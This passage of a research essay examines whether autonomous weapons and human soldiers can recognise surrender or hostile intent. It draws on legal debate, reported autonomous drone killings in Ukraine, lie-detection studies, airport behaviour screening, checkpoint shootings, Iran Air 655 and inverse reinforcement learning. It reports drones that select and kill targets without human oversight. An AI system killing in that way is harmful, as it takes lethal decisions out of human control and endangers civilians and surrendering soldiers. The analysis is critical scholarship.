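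The time between launch and impact matters too. Sparrow describes a weapon as being on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check for signs of surrender before firing. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and the target ship's crew could surrender in that time. If the torpedo then sank the ship, Sparrow would call it a tragedy but not a war crime. On a "long leash", an undersea vehicle might hunt all military shipping across a wide area and strike a ship months after its own release, when nobody has checked whether that ship has surrendered.

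For each target, the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered is the chance that the target has surrendered multiplied by the chance that the weapon fails to recognise it. If 1 target in 1,000 surrenders during a short flight, that risk is 0.1% for a weapon that can't recognise surrender. If 1 in 10 of the targets that a long-range weapon meets has surrendered, the weapon must recognise 99% of surrenders to keep the risk at 0.1%.

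Even if the risks were equal, Sparrow is not sure that the two uses would be equally acceptable. The duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person in danger, and an average calculated before launch may not satisfy it. An army that releases a weapon it knows to be poor at recognising surrender may also be failing to protect its enemies' chance to surrender. But the law allows some anti-tank and naval mines, which can't recognise surrender either, and Sparrow remains "conflicted" about the long leash. The comparison with mines seems weakest for weapons that hunt people, because a soldier who has surrendered can avoid a mine by staying put but can't stop a drone from coming.

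### Is a clear signal enough?

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics of autonomous weapons demand more than the law does. Article 41 protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and attackers have no duty to "divine the secret intentions of their enemies". Soldiers must make that intention clear, for example by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, showing a white flag or saying so. Sparrow knew of no widely agreed way for aircraft to surrender, but Wood cites the ICRC's commentary for signals pilots can use, such as waggling the aircraft's wings. A soldier who waves a white flag while still shooting gets no protection.

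This answers the argument from three intentions well. It replaces a hidden label with one an observer can check, which is whether a person has given a recognised signal and done nothing hostile since. A machine with a good enough view could often establish both without knowing what the person wants.

How clearly an attacker must be able to see an enemy depends on the circumstances. Under the Rendulic rule, which comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War, courts judge commanders and soldiers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Soldiers clearing a trench can see and hear whether an enemy is badly wounded, while the pilot of a fast jet can't. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting affect what we can expect of them.

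On its own, this would reward an army for buying drones with poor cameras. Wood tries to prevent that by treating a weapon's limitations as restrictions on where commanders may use it, not as an excuse for what it does. A weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy soldier would be unlawful. Wood infers that all autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless commanders use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for single strikes. In practice this is close to Sparrow's tight leash, although Wood counts Sparrow among the critics.

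Feigned surrender is still a problem. Wood argues that the recognised gestures either are, or come with, acts that remove a soldier's ability to do harm, in which case sincerity would hardly matter. But a soldier with both hands up may have a grenade under his coat, and Wood's footnotes acknowledge that an unarmed person can still kill. A machine that follows Wood's rule will therefore spare impostors as well as sincere soldiers, at least until the impostors attack. Wood notes that fighting on under a signal of surrender is perfidy, which establishes who is to blame but doesn't help the machine tell them apart.

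A false surrender may do less harm when the captor is a machine. In the surrender game, an army that lost 10 from each false surrender could tolerate up to 1 false surrender in 11. If an impostor can destroy only a cheap drone, and the loss falls to 0.5, the army can tolerate up to 2 in 3. But someone eventually has to search the prisoners and lead them away, and an impostor can wait to attack that person.

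### Soldiers who can't hurt the machine

In their 2021 paper, Umbrello and Wood use a different part of Article 41, which protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". They imagine a column of tanks meeting a platoon of enemy infantry in the desert. The infantry have rifles but nothing that could damage a tank, and apparently no radio to call for help. They haven't surrendered and may be eager to fight. Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews should still treat the infantry as *hors de combat*, because the infantry can't affect the battle.

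If the tanks were escorting foot soldiers, the same infantry would be lawful targets, because their rifles could kill the escorted soldiers. Umbrello and Wood give a parallel example of an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, flying over a company of fighters who can't harm it. If the drone is alone, it arguably shouldn't attack them, but it may if it is protecting commandos on the ground. The fighters' protection from attack lasts only while they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. If the stronger side orders them to throw down their weapons, they must obey or become targets again.

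This proposal largely avoids the problem of hidden intent. What soldiers can do depends on their weapons, their position and whom they can reach, all of which are easier to observe than their intent. The proposal would also protect more people as machines became harder to damage.

It would still be difficult to apply, because a drone would have to determine whether the fighters had a hidden radio and whether friendly troops or civilians were within their reach. Umbrello and Wood accept that such judgements were beyond the technology of the time, and want commanders to keep the final say over how these weapons treat enemy soldiers. They also don't directly answer the objection that armies may lawfully bomb a train carrying tanks and crews to a distant front, even if the people on board can't defend themselves.

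Their exception for fighters who could harm someone else could be very wide. Riflemen who pose no danger to a drone today may shoot at its owner's infantry tomorrow, and few armies seem likely to spare them just because they cannot harm the drone. Wood also seems to have become more doubtful. The 2021 paper relied on the ICRC commentary's statement that a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat*. In 2026, Wood called this position "arguably incorrect", because enemies who are neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight, even if it means certain death.

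### What machines and their operators have recognised

Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some systems already do. The evidence for this is thin. A footnote mentions South Korean sentry systems that "are claimed to" have long been able to demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it, but it cites two articles from 2015 and gives no error rates.

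Software that estimates the position of a person's limbs from video is now common, so raised hands shouldn't be very hard to recognise in a clear picture. On a battlefield, smoke, darkness or a wall may hide part of the body, and a rifle on the ground may fill only a few pixels of a drone's image. An army would need to know how often its system failed in those conditions.

Machine vision has improved a lot since Sparrow wrote. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that drones in Ukraine widely use it in the last stage of an attack to lock onto a target an operator has already chosen. But following a vehicle is easier than deciding whether the person beside it is surrendering.

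Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones and ground robots operated by people. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drone's operators dropped a note telling him to follow it, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots. These cases show that a soldier can express an intention to surrender through a camera, but they are not evidence that software would have recognised it.

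Operators also use these machines to kill. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how Ukrainian operators killed five Russian soldiers hiding in buildings north of Dobropillya, using three aerial drones and two ground robots, each carrying a large-calibre machine gun. The soldiers never heard the robots, so they had no chance to surrender, but lawyers don't usually think an attacker has to offer that chance.

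Ukraine has several thousand ground robots, and its attacks with them depend on a reliable connection, often through the Starlink satellite network. Russia is working with China on ways to block it. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to work hard on making the robots autonomous. If it succeeds, there may be no operator watching the camera feed to notice a soldier raising his hands in surrender.

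### Reported killings by autonomous drones

Claims about the first killing by an autonomous weapon need some care. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The panel's report doesn't make clear whether those drones killed anyone, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021).

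The earliest reported deaths caused by fully autonomous drones date from around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces launched ten drones that cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. New Scientist first reported the test on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the New Scientist article, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area.

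The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Nobody watched the killings through the drones' cameras. Tom's Hardware reports that operators flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is literally true, no signal of surrender could have saved anyone in the area, and the test would be hard to reconcile even with Wood's permissive reading of the law.

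There is more physical evidence about an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported on 24 August that a Russian Molniya drone guided entirely by AI had killed three civilians there. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The drone was heading for propane tanks but hit a wall first and exploded.

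Ukrainian investigators told the newspaper that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. Inside they found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that these computers are not sold in Russia but are available through resale markets. Investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks its final target itself.

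The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They don't show how the drones chose their targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates would be just as silent. The evidence for how they chose targets comes from the software. Ukrainian experts examined it and said it showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Meduza notes that reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the article.

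Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, but Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, there were no reports of deaths from attacks in these tests.

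Neither of the two fatal attacks shows how well a machine can recognise surrender. At Chasiv Yar, the drones were reportedly set to destroy whatever they found. In Zaporizhzhia, the victims were civilians who died because a drone missed some fuel tanks, so software that recognised raised hands would not have saved them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia when the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. International criminal law requires intent, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Wood would hold the person who launched the weapon responsible for choosing to use it there. An investigator would still need to know what happened. A drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's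 log, according to Small Wars Journal, so there may be no record if one of the soldiers at Chasiv Yar raised his hands before he died.

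## How well have people and machines judged hostile intent in practice?

Neuroscientists discovered cells in the brains of monkeys that are active both when the animal makes a movement and when it watches another make it. Some researchers concluded that people read minds in a similar way, by simulating the movements they see. *The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005) argues against this theory with a thought experiment in which Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde make identical movements as they cut into a body with a scalpel, Jekyll to save a patient and Hyde to commit murder. Simulating either man's movements gives the same result, so an observer couldn't identify the murderer by simulation alone.

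The movements in the example are identical by assumption. Real people with different intentions might move differently without knowing it, and psychologists have tested this with a more ordinary task than surgery.

### Reaching for a bottle

Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, used infrared cameras to track markers on the hands of 17 people as they reached for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. They calculated 16 features of each movement, such as the height of the wrist, at ten points between the start of the reach and the grasp. A statistical program used these features to sort the movements by intention and was right 92.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

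If the program did as well on new movements, its two error rates would add up to about 0.15, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of grasp would be at least 0.85, compared with 0.2 at the imaginary checkpoint. The 0.85 may be too high, because the researchers tested the program on one movement at a time after training it on the rest, which presumably included other grasps by the same person. People have their own ways of moving, and *Doing It Your Way* reports that some styles are harder to read than others.

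New volunteers then watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. With the 100 most typical grasps, they reached an average AUC of 0.61. A second group watched 256 grasps, including unusual ones. They answered correctly 52% of the time and scored an AUC of 0.53, which is too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing. Cavallo and colleagues worked out which features the observers relied on. For example, a high wrist late in the reach made them more likely to answer "drink". The researchers used these features to pick 100 grasps that people should find easy to read, and a third group got 68% of those right.

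The second group's poor score was therefore a failure of perception. The movements contained plenty of information about what the person would do next, and a program could detect it from precise measurements. This suggests a practical test for other cases. If some observer or instrument succeeded with much the same evidence, then that evidence contained the information that others missed.

Later results are mixed. Observers in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* classified about 74% of grasps correctly. But most of these studies show observers a side-view close-up of an arm and an object. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) used more natural scenes, and its observers couldn't tell the intentions apart.

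These findings don't extend very far to hidden hostility. People grip a bottle differently for drinking and for pouring because the next movement is different. But pouring a friend a glass of water takes the same movement as pouring a victim a glass of poisoned water. Jekyll and Hyde likewise have to make the same next cut. Movement might reveal that a soldier with raised hands is about to reach for a grenade, perhaps a fraction of a second early, but it is much less likely to reveal that he plans to do so in an hour. The volunteers also had no reason to disguise what they were doing.

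### Telling lies from truths

People who hide hostile plans usually have to lie about them, so research on lie detection comes closer to the problem. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each assessed 16 statements from 16 strangers, and each statement lasted a little under a minute. The experimenters gave the judges no special equipment or training.

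In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judging whether others were lying were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so their two error rates add up to about 0.9, compared with 1 for guessing. The best of 292 groups got 73% right, and fewer than one in seven got more than 60%. After allowing for chance differences between small samples, Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy hardly varied between studies.

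Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. Similarly, a sentry who starts flagging drivers who slow down catches more attackers but also flags more harmless drivers.

Bond and DePaulo disagree with the common view that 54% accuracy is negligible, because on a standard scale the effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. That comparison is fair within psychology, but it doesn't make the ability useful to someone who has to decide whether to shoot.

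*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) describes one proposed explanation for why people are so bad at detecting lies, which is that they have a false idea of how liars behave. If so, training could help a lot, because judges would only need to learn the right signs. Another possibility is that liars and honest people behave almost alike, in which case training can do little.

There is evidence both that people look for the wrong signs of lying and that the real signs are weak. *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a meta-analysis in which people moved their hands, feet and legs less when they lied, although most people expect them to move more. In another meta-analysis, even the most studied signs, such as fidgeting and avoiding eye contact, were only weakly connected with lying. Police officers and others with relevant training were no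 better than anyone else at detecting lies. The weakness of the signs seems the more serious obstacle, since decades of research have not found strong ones for trainers to teach.

These experiments differ from a checkpoint in ways that could make accuracy there higher or lower. Most used equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the same data with this in mind. People who tend to believe others will score higher where lies are rare, without being any better at spotting them. The stakes were also usually low. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. A bomber might therefore look more deceptive than a student telling a small lie, but so might an honest driver facing a row of rifles.

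### Watching passengers at airports

The largest attempt to put behaviour detection into practice was probably SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), a programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). By 2012, about 3,000 officers worked on it at 176 airports, and it had cost some $900 million since 2007. The TSA's strategic plan said that behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

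Officers watched the security queue in pairs, usually spending less than 30 seconds on each passenger, and gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points were searched while the officers chatted with them and watched for further signs. This took 13 minutes on average. If the points rose further, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police.

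GAO analysed two years of records from 49 airports. Officers had picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. That is 0.6% of those picked out, and each arrest took roughly 36 hours of searching and conversation. The recorded reasons for the arrests were forged documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". Officials had also passed on 50 to 60 cases for investigation of possible links to terrorism, but they rarely heard the outcomes. Nobody could therefore say how many passengers with hostile plans the officers had caught or missed.

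The officers also applied the signs very differently. In 160 hours of work, some picked out no passengers and others picked out as many as 26. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said people could interpret some of the signs differently.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, had tried to test the programme. In a study published in 2011, it compared 23,265 passengers whom officers picked out for their behaviour with 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. DHS concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. Passengers counted as high-risk if they carried forged documents or seriously prohibited items, or if they were arrested.

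GAO found that the comparison was unfair. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 6 points led to a search and 10 to a call to the police. Passengers picked out for their behaviour started the search with at least 6 points, so they needed at most 4 more for officers to call the police. Those chosen at random started with few or none. The police therefore saw far more of the first group and had more chances to arrest them. The officers also knew who belonged to which group, so they may have searched the random passengers less carefully. Some of the random choices weren't random either. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.

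Even a fair comparison would not have measured how well hostile intent was detected. A person with an outstanding warrant has a reason to be nervous near the police but may not want to harm anyone. GAO cites a 2008 report for the US Department of Defense that criticised studies for counting success in finding drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists.

In an airport study from another country, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who shared their physical characteristics. They concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to behaviour.

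DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It objected that much of the research GAO relied on had nothing to do with airports, and that unpublished government studies supported behaviour detection. GAO replied that it had reviewed the studies officials gave it, and that the published research included high-stakes settings such as a police interview with an accused murderer. DHS also argued that SPOT looked for fear and stress and didn't try to identify liars or terrorists specifically. That aim is more modest than the one in the TSA's plan, but it increases the overlap between hostile and harmless passengers, because many harmless passengers are afraid of flying or late for a plane.

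DHS and GAO also disagreed about the signs. DHS's study found that 14 of 41 signs were more common among high-risk passengers. GAO repeated the analysis with more of the data and found 18, but it also found 20 that were more common among low-risk passengers on at least one measure. DHS called this misleading. GAO considered the records too unreliable for such an analysis, so neither count is strong evidence.

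After 2013 the TSA reduced the programme's funding, shortened its list of signs to 36 and collected 178 sources to support them. The signs included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, which left 28 of the 36 signs with none. In a separate review that year, GAO noted that the TSA still had no data on how effective behaviour detection was. After ten years and many millions of passengers, there was no good evidence that the officers could spot a dangerous passenger, though they may sometimes have done so.

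A machine might do better, since a camera records much that an officer watching a queue will miss. In 2013, GAO described software for combining body movement, vocal stress and facial expressions as in early development. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on fleeting facial expressions that people can't fully suppress. Analysts could connect these with lying by going through video frame by frame, which took hours. Software can now analyse video in real time, but that doesn't show that an expression reveals a plan to attack. Amram's 2026 experiment with language models is more encouraging, because a base model detected a hidden wish to harm that other judges missed. But Amram knew the right answers, whereas the TSA doesn't know which passengers were planning an attack.

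### Shootings at checkpoints

In March 2010, General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, told troops by video, "We've shot an amazing number of people," and said that to his knowledge none had proved to be a real threat. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports military figures showing that American and NATO troops at checkpoints and in convoys had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer.

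One of the dead was Mohammed Yonus, a 36-year-old imam who was driving to the religious school where he taught. A passing convoy opened fire on his car in eastern Kabul while his two sons were inside.

Military statistics recorded 95 such shootings, but McChrystal was talking only about cases in which someone got hurt, which may not be all of them. If all 95 did hurt someone, and even 3% of such cars carried a bomb or weapons, the chance of finding none would be about 6%. The soldiers' signs of danger were therefore very weak evidence in the cases where they acted on them, much as one would expect when attackers are rare.

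McChrystal's statement is good evidence about false alarms, but it can't be used to work out the miss rate because the figures don't show how many attackers the soldiers failed to stop. The figures may also leave out some real attackers whom soldiers fired on, since a car that blew up under fire could have been recorded as a suicide attack instead of a checkpoint shooting. They also exclude shootings by private security contractors.

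A soldier had asked McChrystal whether the army could explain to local people which behaviour it found threatening. The general agreed that it should, according to the transcript in Talking Points Memo's *We’ve Shot ‘An Amazing Number Of People’ Who Were Not Threats*. Drivers "may not have known how they were supposed to respond", he said, and may have panicked at a warning shot. He added that many of the cars had families in them. Seeing children in the back seat gave soldiers a reason to hesitate but did not prove that the car was safe, because they could not tell from where they stood whether there was a bomb in the boot.

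McChrystal had already tightened the rules on the use of force. The United Nations found that deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third in 2009, but deaths from checkpoint and convoy shootings by foreign and Afghan forces fell only from 41 to 36. One likely reason is that a commander can forbid an air strike, but soldiers who are allowed to fire on threatening cars must still decide which cars are threatening.

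The armies in Afghanistan didn't agree on that either. Gaston (2019) points out in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* that the law of war doesn't address soldiers' right to defend themselves, and that few states have fully set out their own standards. Gaston's earlier study gave the example of the shepherd on the phone, whom one commander would have spared and others might have shot. An investigation that clears a soldier may therefore show only that the shooting met that army's standard, not that the person shot was dangerous.

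Army files on shootings in Iraq show how little such investigations sometimes establish. In one case from the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, a patrol found a car with an Iraqi man inside, dead from a bullet wound to the head. In a typed statement, the investigating officer said that the soldiers had acted within the rules of engagement, but a handwritten statement on the same page read, "Proper escalation of force not used." Nobody took statements from Iraqi witnesses. Anyone using such files to count correct and mistaken shootings would have to guess how to classify this one.

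### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, although the radar of the ship's Aegis air-defence system, one of the most advanced in the US Navy, had tracked the plane correctly.

The mistake came partly from a reused track number. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the ship's computer first labelled the airliner track 4474. It then adopted the number that another American ship, USS *Sides*, was using for the same plane, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When Captain Will Rogers of *Vincennes* asked what 4474 was doing, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing and flying at about 360 knots.

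David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, correctly concluded that the plane was an airliner. His ship's radar showed it climbing gradually, and it gave off none of the electronic signals of an F-14. But he assumed that *Vincennes* had better information than he did, and he didn't pass on his assessment.

By the test from the grasping experiment, the information was clearly there, because Carlson had used it to reach the right answer. The crew of *Vincennes* also misidentified the aircraft, which was a mistake about status, not intent. A better display could have corrected that mistake. But if the aircraft had been an F-14, Rogers would still have had to decide whether the pilot meant to attack, and a better display could not have answered that question.

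Admiral William Crowe, the most senior officer in the US armed forces, defended Rogers. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes him as saying that Rogers could hardly have protected his ship and also cleared up every ambiguity in the time he had. In a memorandum printed with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defence secretary approved the findings and told the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure. Crowe's defence is a reasonable judgement of one captain under pressure, but a less convincing account of why the airliner was lost, since a single radio message from *Sides* might have saved it.

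### A platoon leader's case for human judgement

Ramos, who led the Ranger platoon that fired on the wrong location in 2009, concludes from the incident that people must keep making lethal decisions on the ground. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. On a street in wartime, someone at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot, and Ramos doesn't expect more data or computing power to give a machine the judgement to tell which.

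Iran Air 655 fits this division badly. The sky over the Gulf was the kind of setting where Ramos thinks machines do well, and the radar's measurements were correct. People using a confusing numbering system misinterpreted them and shot down the airliner.

The firefight is also an odd example. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. That complaint doesn't apply to Ramos, who made the mistake and described it frankly. The platoon was twenty hours into a battle, had already taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Its leader had trained soldiers, radio intercepts and constant air support, and was still wrong. On its own, this is evidence that human judgement fails under such conditions, not that a machine would have failed more often.

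The mistake was also not about intent, because the question was only whether the enemy was there, not what the people at that location were planning. The system that Ramos thinks might have helped would not necessarily have exposed this failure of perception, because the three reports agreed. Suppose each report is five times as likely when the enemy really is there. Three independent reports would then multiply the odds by 125. But if the snipers and machine-gunners saw enemy fighters partly because the intercepts had led them to expect some, the three reports might provide little more evidence than one. A computer that treated them as independent would have reached the same wrong conclusion as Ramos, with higher confidence.

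The lie-detection results don't refute Ramos either. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the people they were judging, so the 54% applies to strangers, and we can infer little from it about a soldier who knows the street. The soldiers at Afghan checkpoints, though, were mostly judging strangers, with even less time than the volunteers in the experiments.

A test of whether soldiers or machines judge better would have to give both the same cases with known answers. The grasping experiment comes closest to this. The program scored 92% and the observers 52%, but the program relied on measuring small differences in movement, which Ramos would expect a machine to do well. A fair test of Ramos's claim would use scenes like the figure at the window, where a soldier's knowledge of the street might be more useful than measurements such as wrist height.

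## Can an agent's goals be worked out from what it does?

The volunteers who watched people reach for a bottle had to predict a hand's movement over the next second or two, but judging whether an agent is hostile requires working out what it is trying to achieve over a much longer time. Machine-learning researchers study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward function, which scores each situation the agent can get into, and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the behaviour and try to infer the reward function.

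The observer knows the possible situations, or states, the actions the agent can take and where those actions lead. The observer also sees some or all of the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor measures the agent's patience. At 0.8, a reward one step away is worth 80% as much as the same reward now. The task is to find the reward function for which the observed policy is best. If this worked for drivers at a checkpoint, a bomber would stand out because the bomber's reward function would give an explosion a high score.

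### Many goals, one route

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour doesn't determine the reward. First, an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so a constant reward fits whatever it does. Second, doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. Amin and Singh consider this harmless, because it is like counting money in cents instead of dollars. The third and more serious reason is that the observer may never have seen the agent in a situation where two possible goals call for different actions.

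Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, carries a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever *y* lies on a shortest path. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in this maze, but moving the walls tells them apart. In one new maze, the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, that would make *y* worth at least a fifth as much as *x*.

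An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to work out an agent's goals. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. They then offer it a choice between staying in a third state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and the third 0.3. The agent accepts a 50% chance of the best state, refuses a 25% chance and accepts 37.5%. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices fix the value to within about a thousandth, and the experimenter can test many states at once in a single environment.

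Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely. Amin and Singh ran a simulation in which they could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. They hid one square worth 10 and five squares worth 1. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a policy in one environment. Their agents don't always take the best action, but they take better actions more often. For such an agent, an observer can pick any value *v(s)* for being in each state *s*, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

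$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here *π(a|s)* is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, *λ* measures how randomly it acts, *γ* is the discount factor, and *T* gives the probability that the action leads to each next state *s'*. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function has 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state add up to 1. The other 10 are the values *v(s)*, which the observer is free to choose.

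The gap exists because an agent may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. An employee who works hard may enjoy the work, or may want the access that comes with trust. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward function can be determined, up to a constant, by observing two agents that share it but have different discount factors or face sufficiently different environments. An impatient employee, for example, would keep working hard if they enjoyed the work but would slack off if they wanted only the access.

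These results show that an agent's goals can in principle be worked out from its behaviour, but their assumptions are hard to meet at a checkpoint. The observer needs either two agents known to share a goal or one agent whose goal stays the same across environments. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it does in rare situations, but a suicide bomber reaches the most important of those situations only once. Most importantly, both papers assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants or falls short in a known way.

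### The agent that always gets it wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is competent. It splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour. The planner may be perfectly rational and pick the best action, or it may make mistakes, as a human's does.

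Take a soldier who can either hand over his rifle or fire it, and who always hands it over. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Reward for handing over | Reward for firing | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to surrender, and is competent | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Wants to fire, and always gets it wrong | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
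| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Hands over the rifle whatever the rewards |

Watching him for longer, or in other places, doesn't help. If *−p* is the planner that does for each reward what *p* would do for its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

in every environment. The two minus signs cancel, so an agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal with perfectly inverted competence.

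Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Turning the first account into the second takes only two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The program for the third account is close to the shortest possible, because any account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

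A preference for simplicity may even favour the wrong account. A realistic account of a person describes many biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that captured all these biases would probably be longer than one that simply listed what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length but don't prove it, and comparisons of program length depend somewhat on the programming language.

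The inverted soldier is less worrying than he sounds, because if he does the opposite of what he wants every time, he will never shoot anyone. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything the agent will do. Which account is correct matters to someone who wants to help the soldier, since an assistant who believed the second account would help him to fire. It also matters if his ability to act on his wants might change.

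A milder form of the problem is common at checkpoints. A driver who speeds up after a warning shot could be a competent attacker or a frightened person making a bad decision. The more competent the soldiers assume the driver to be, the more hostile the driver will seem. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and conclude that nobody can learn them from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A foreign soldier's assumptions may therefore be a poor guide to local drivers.

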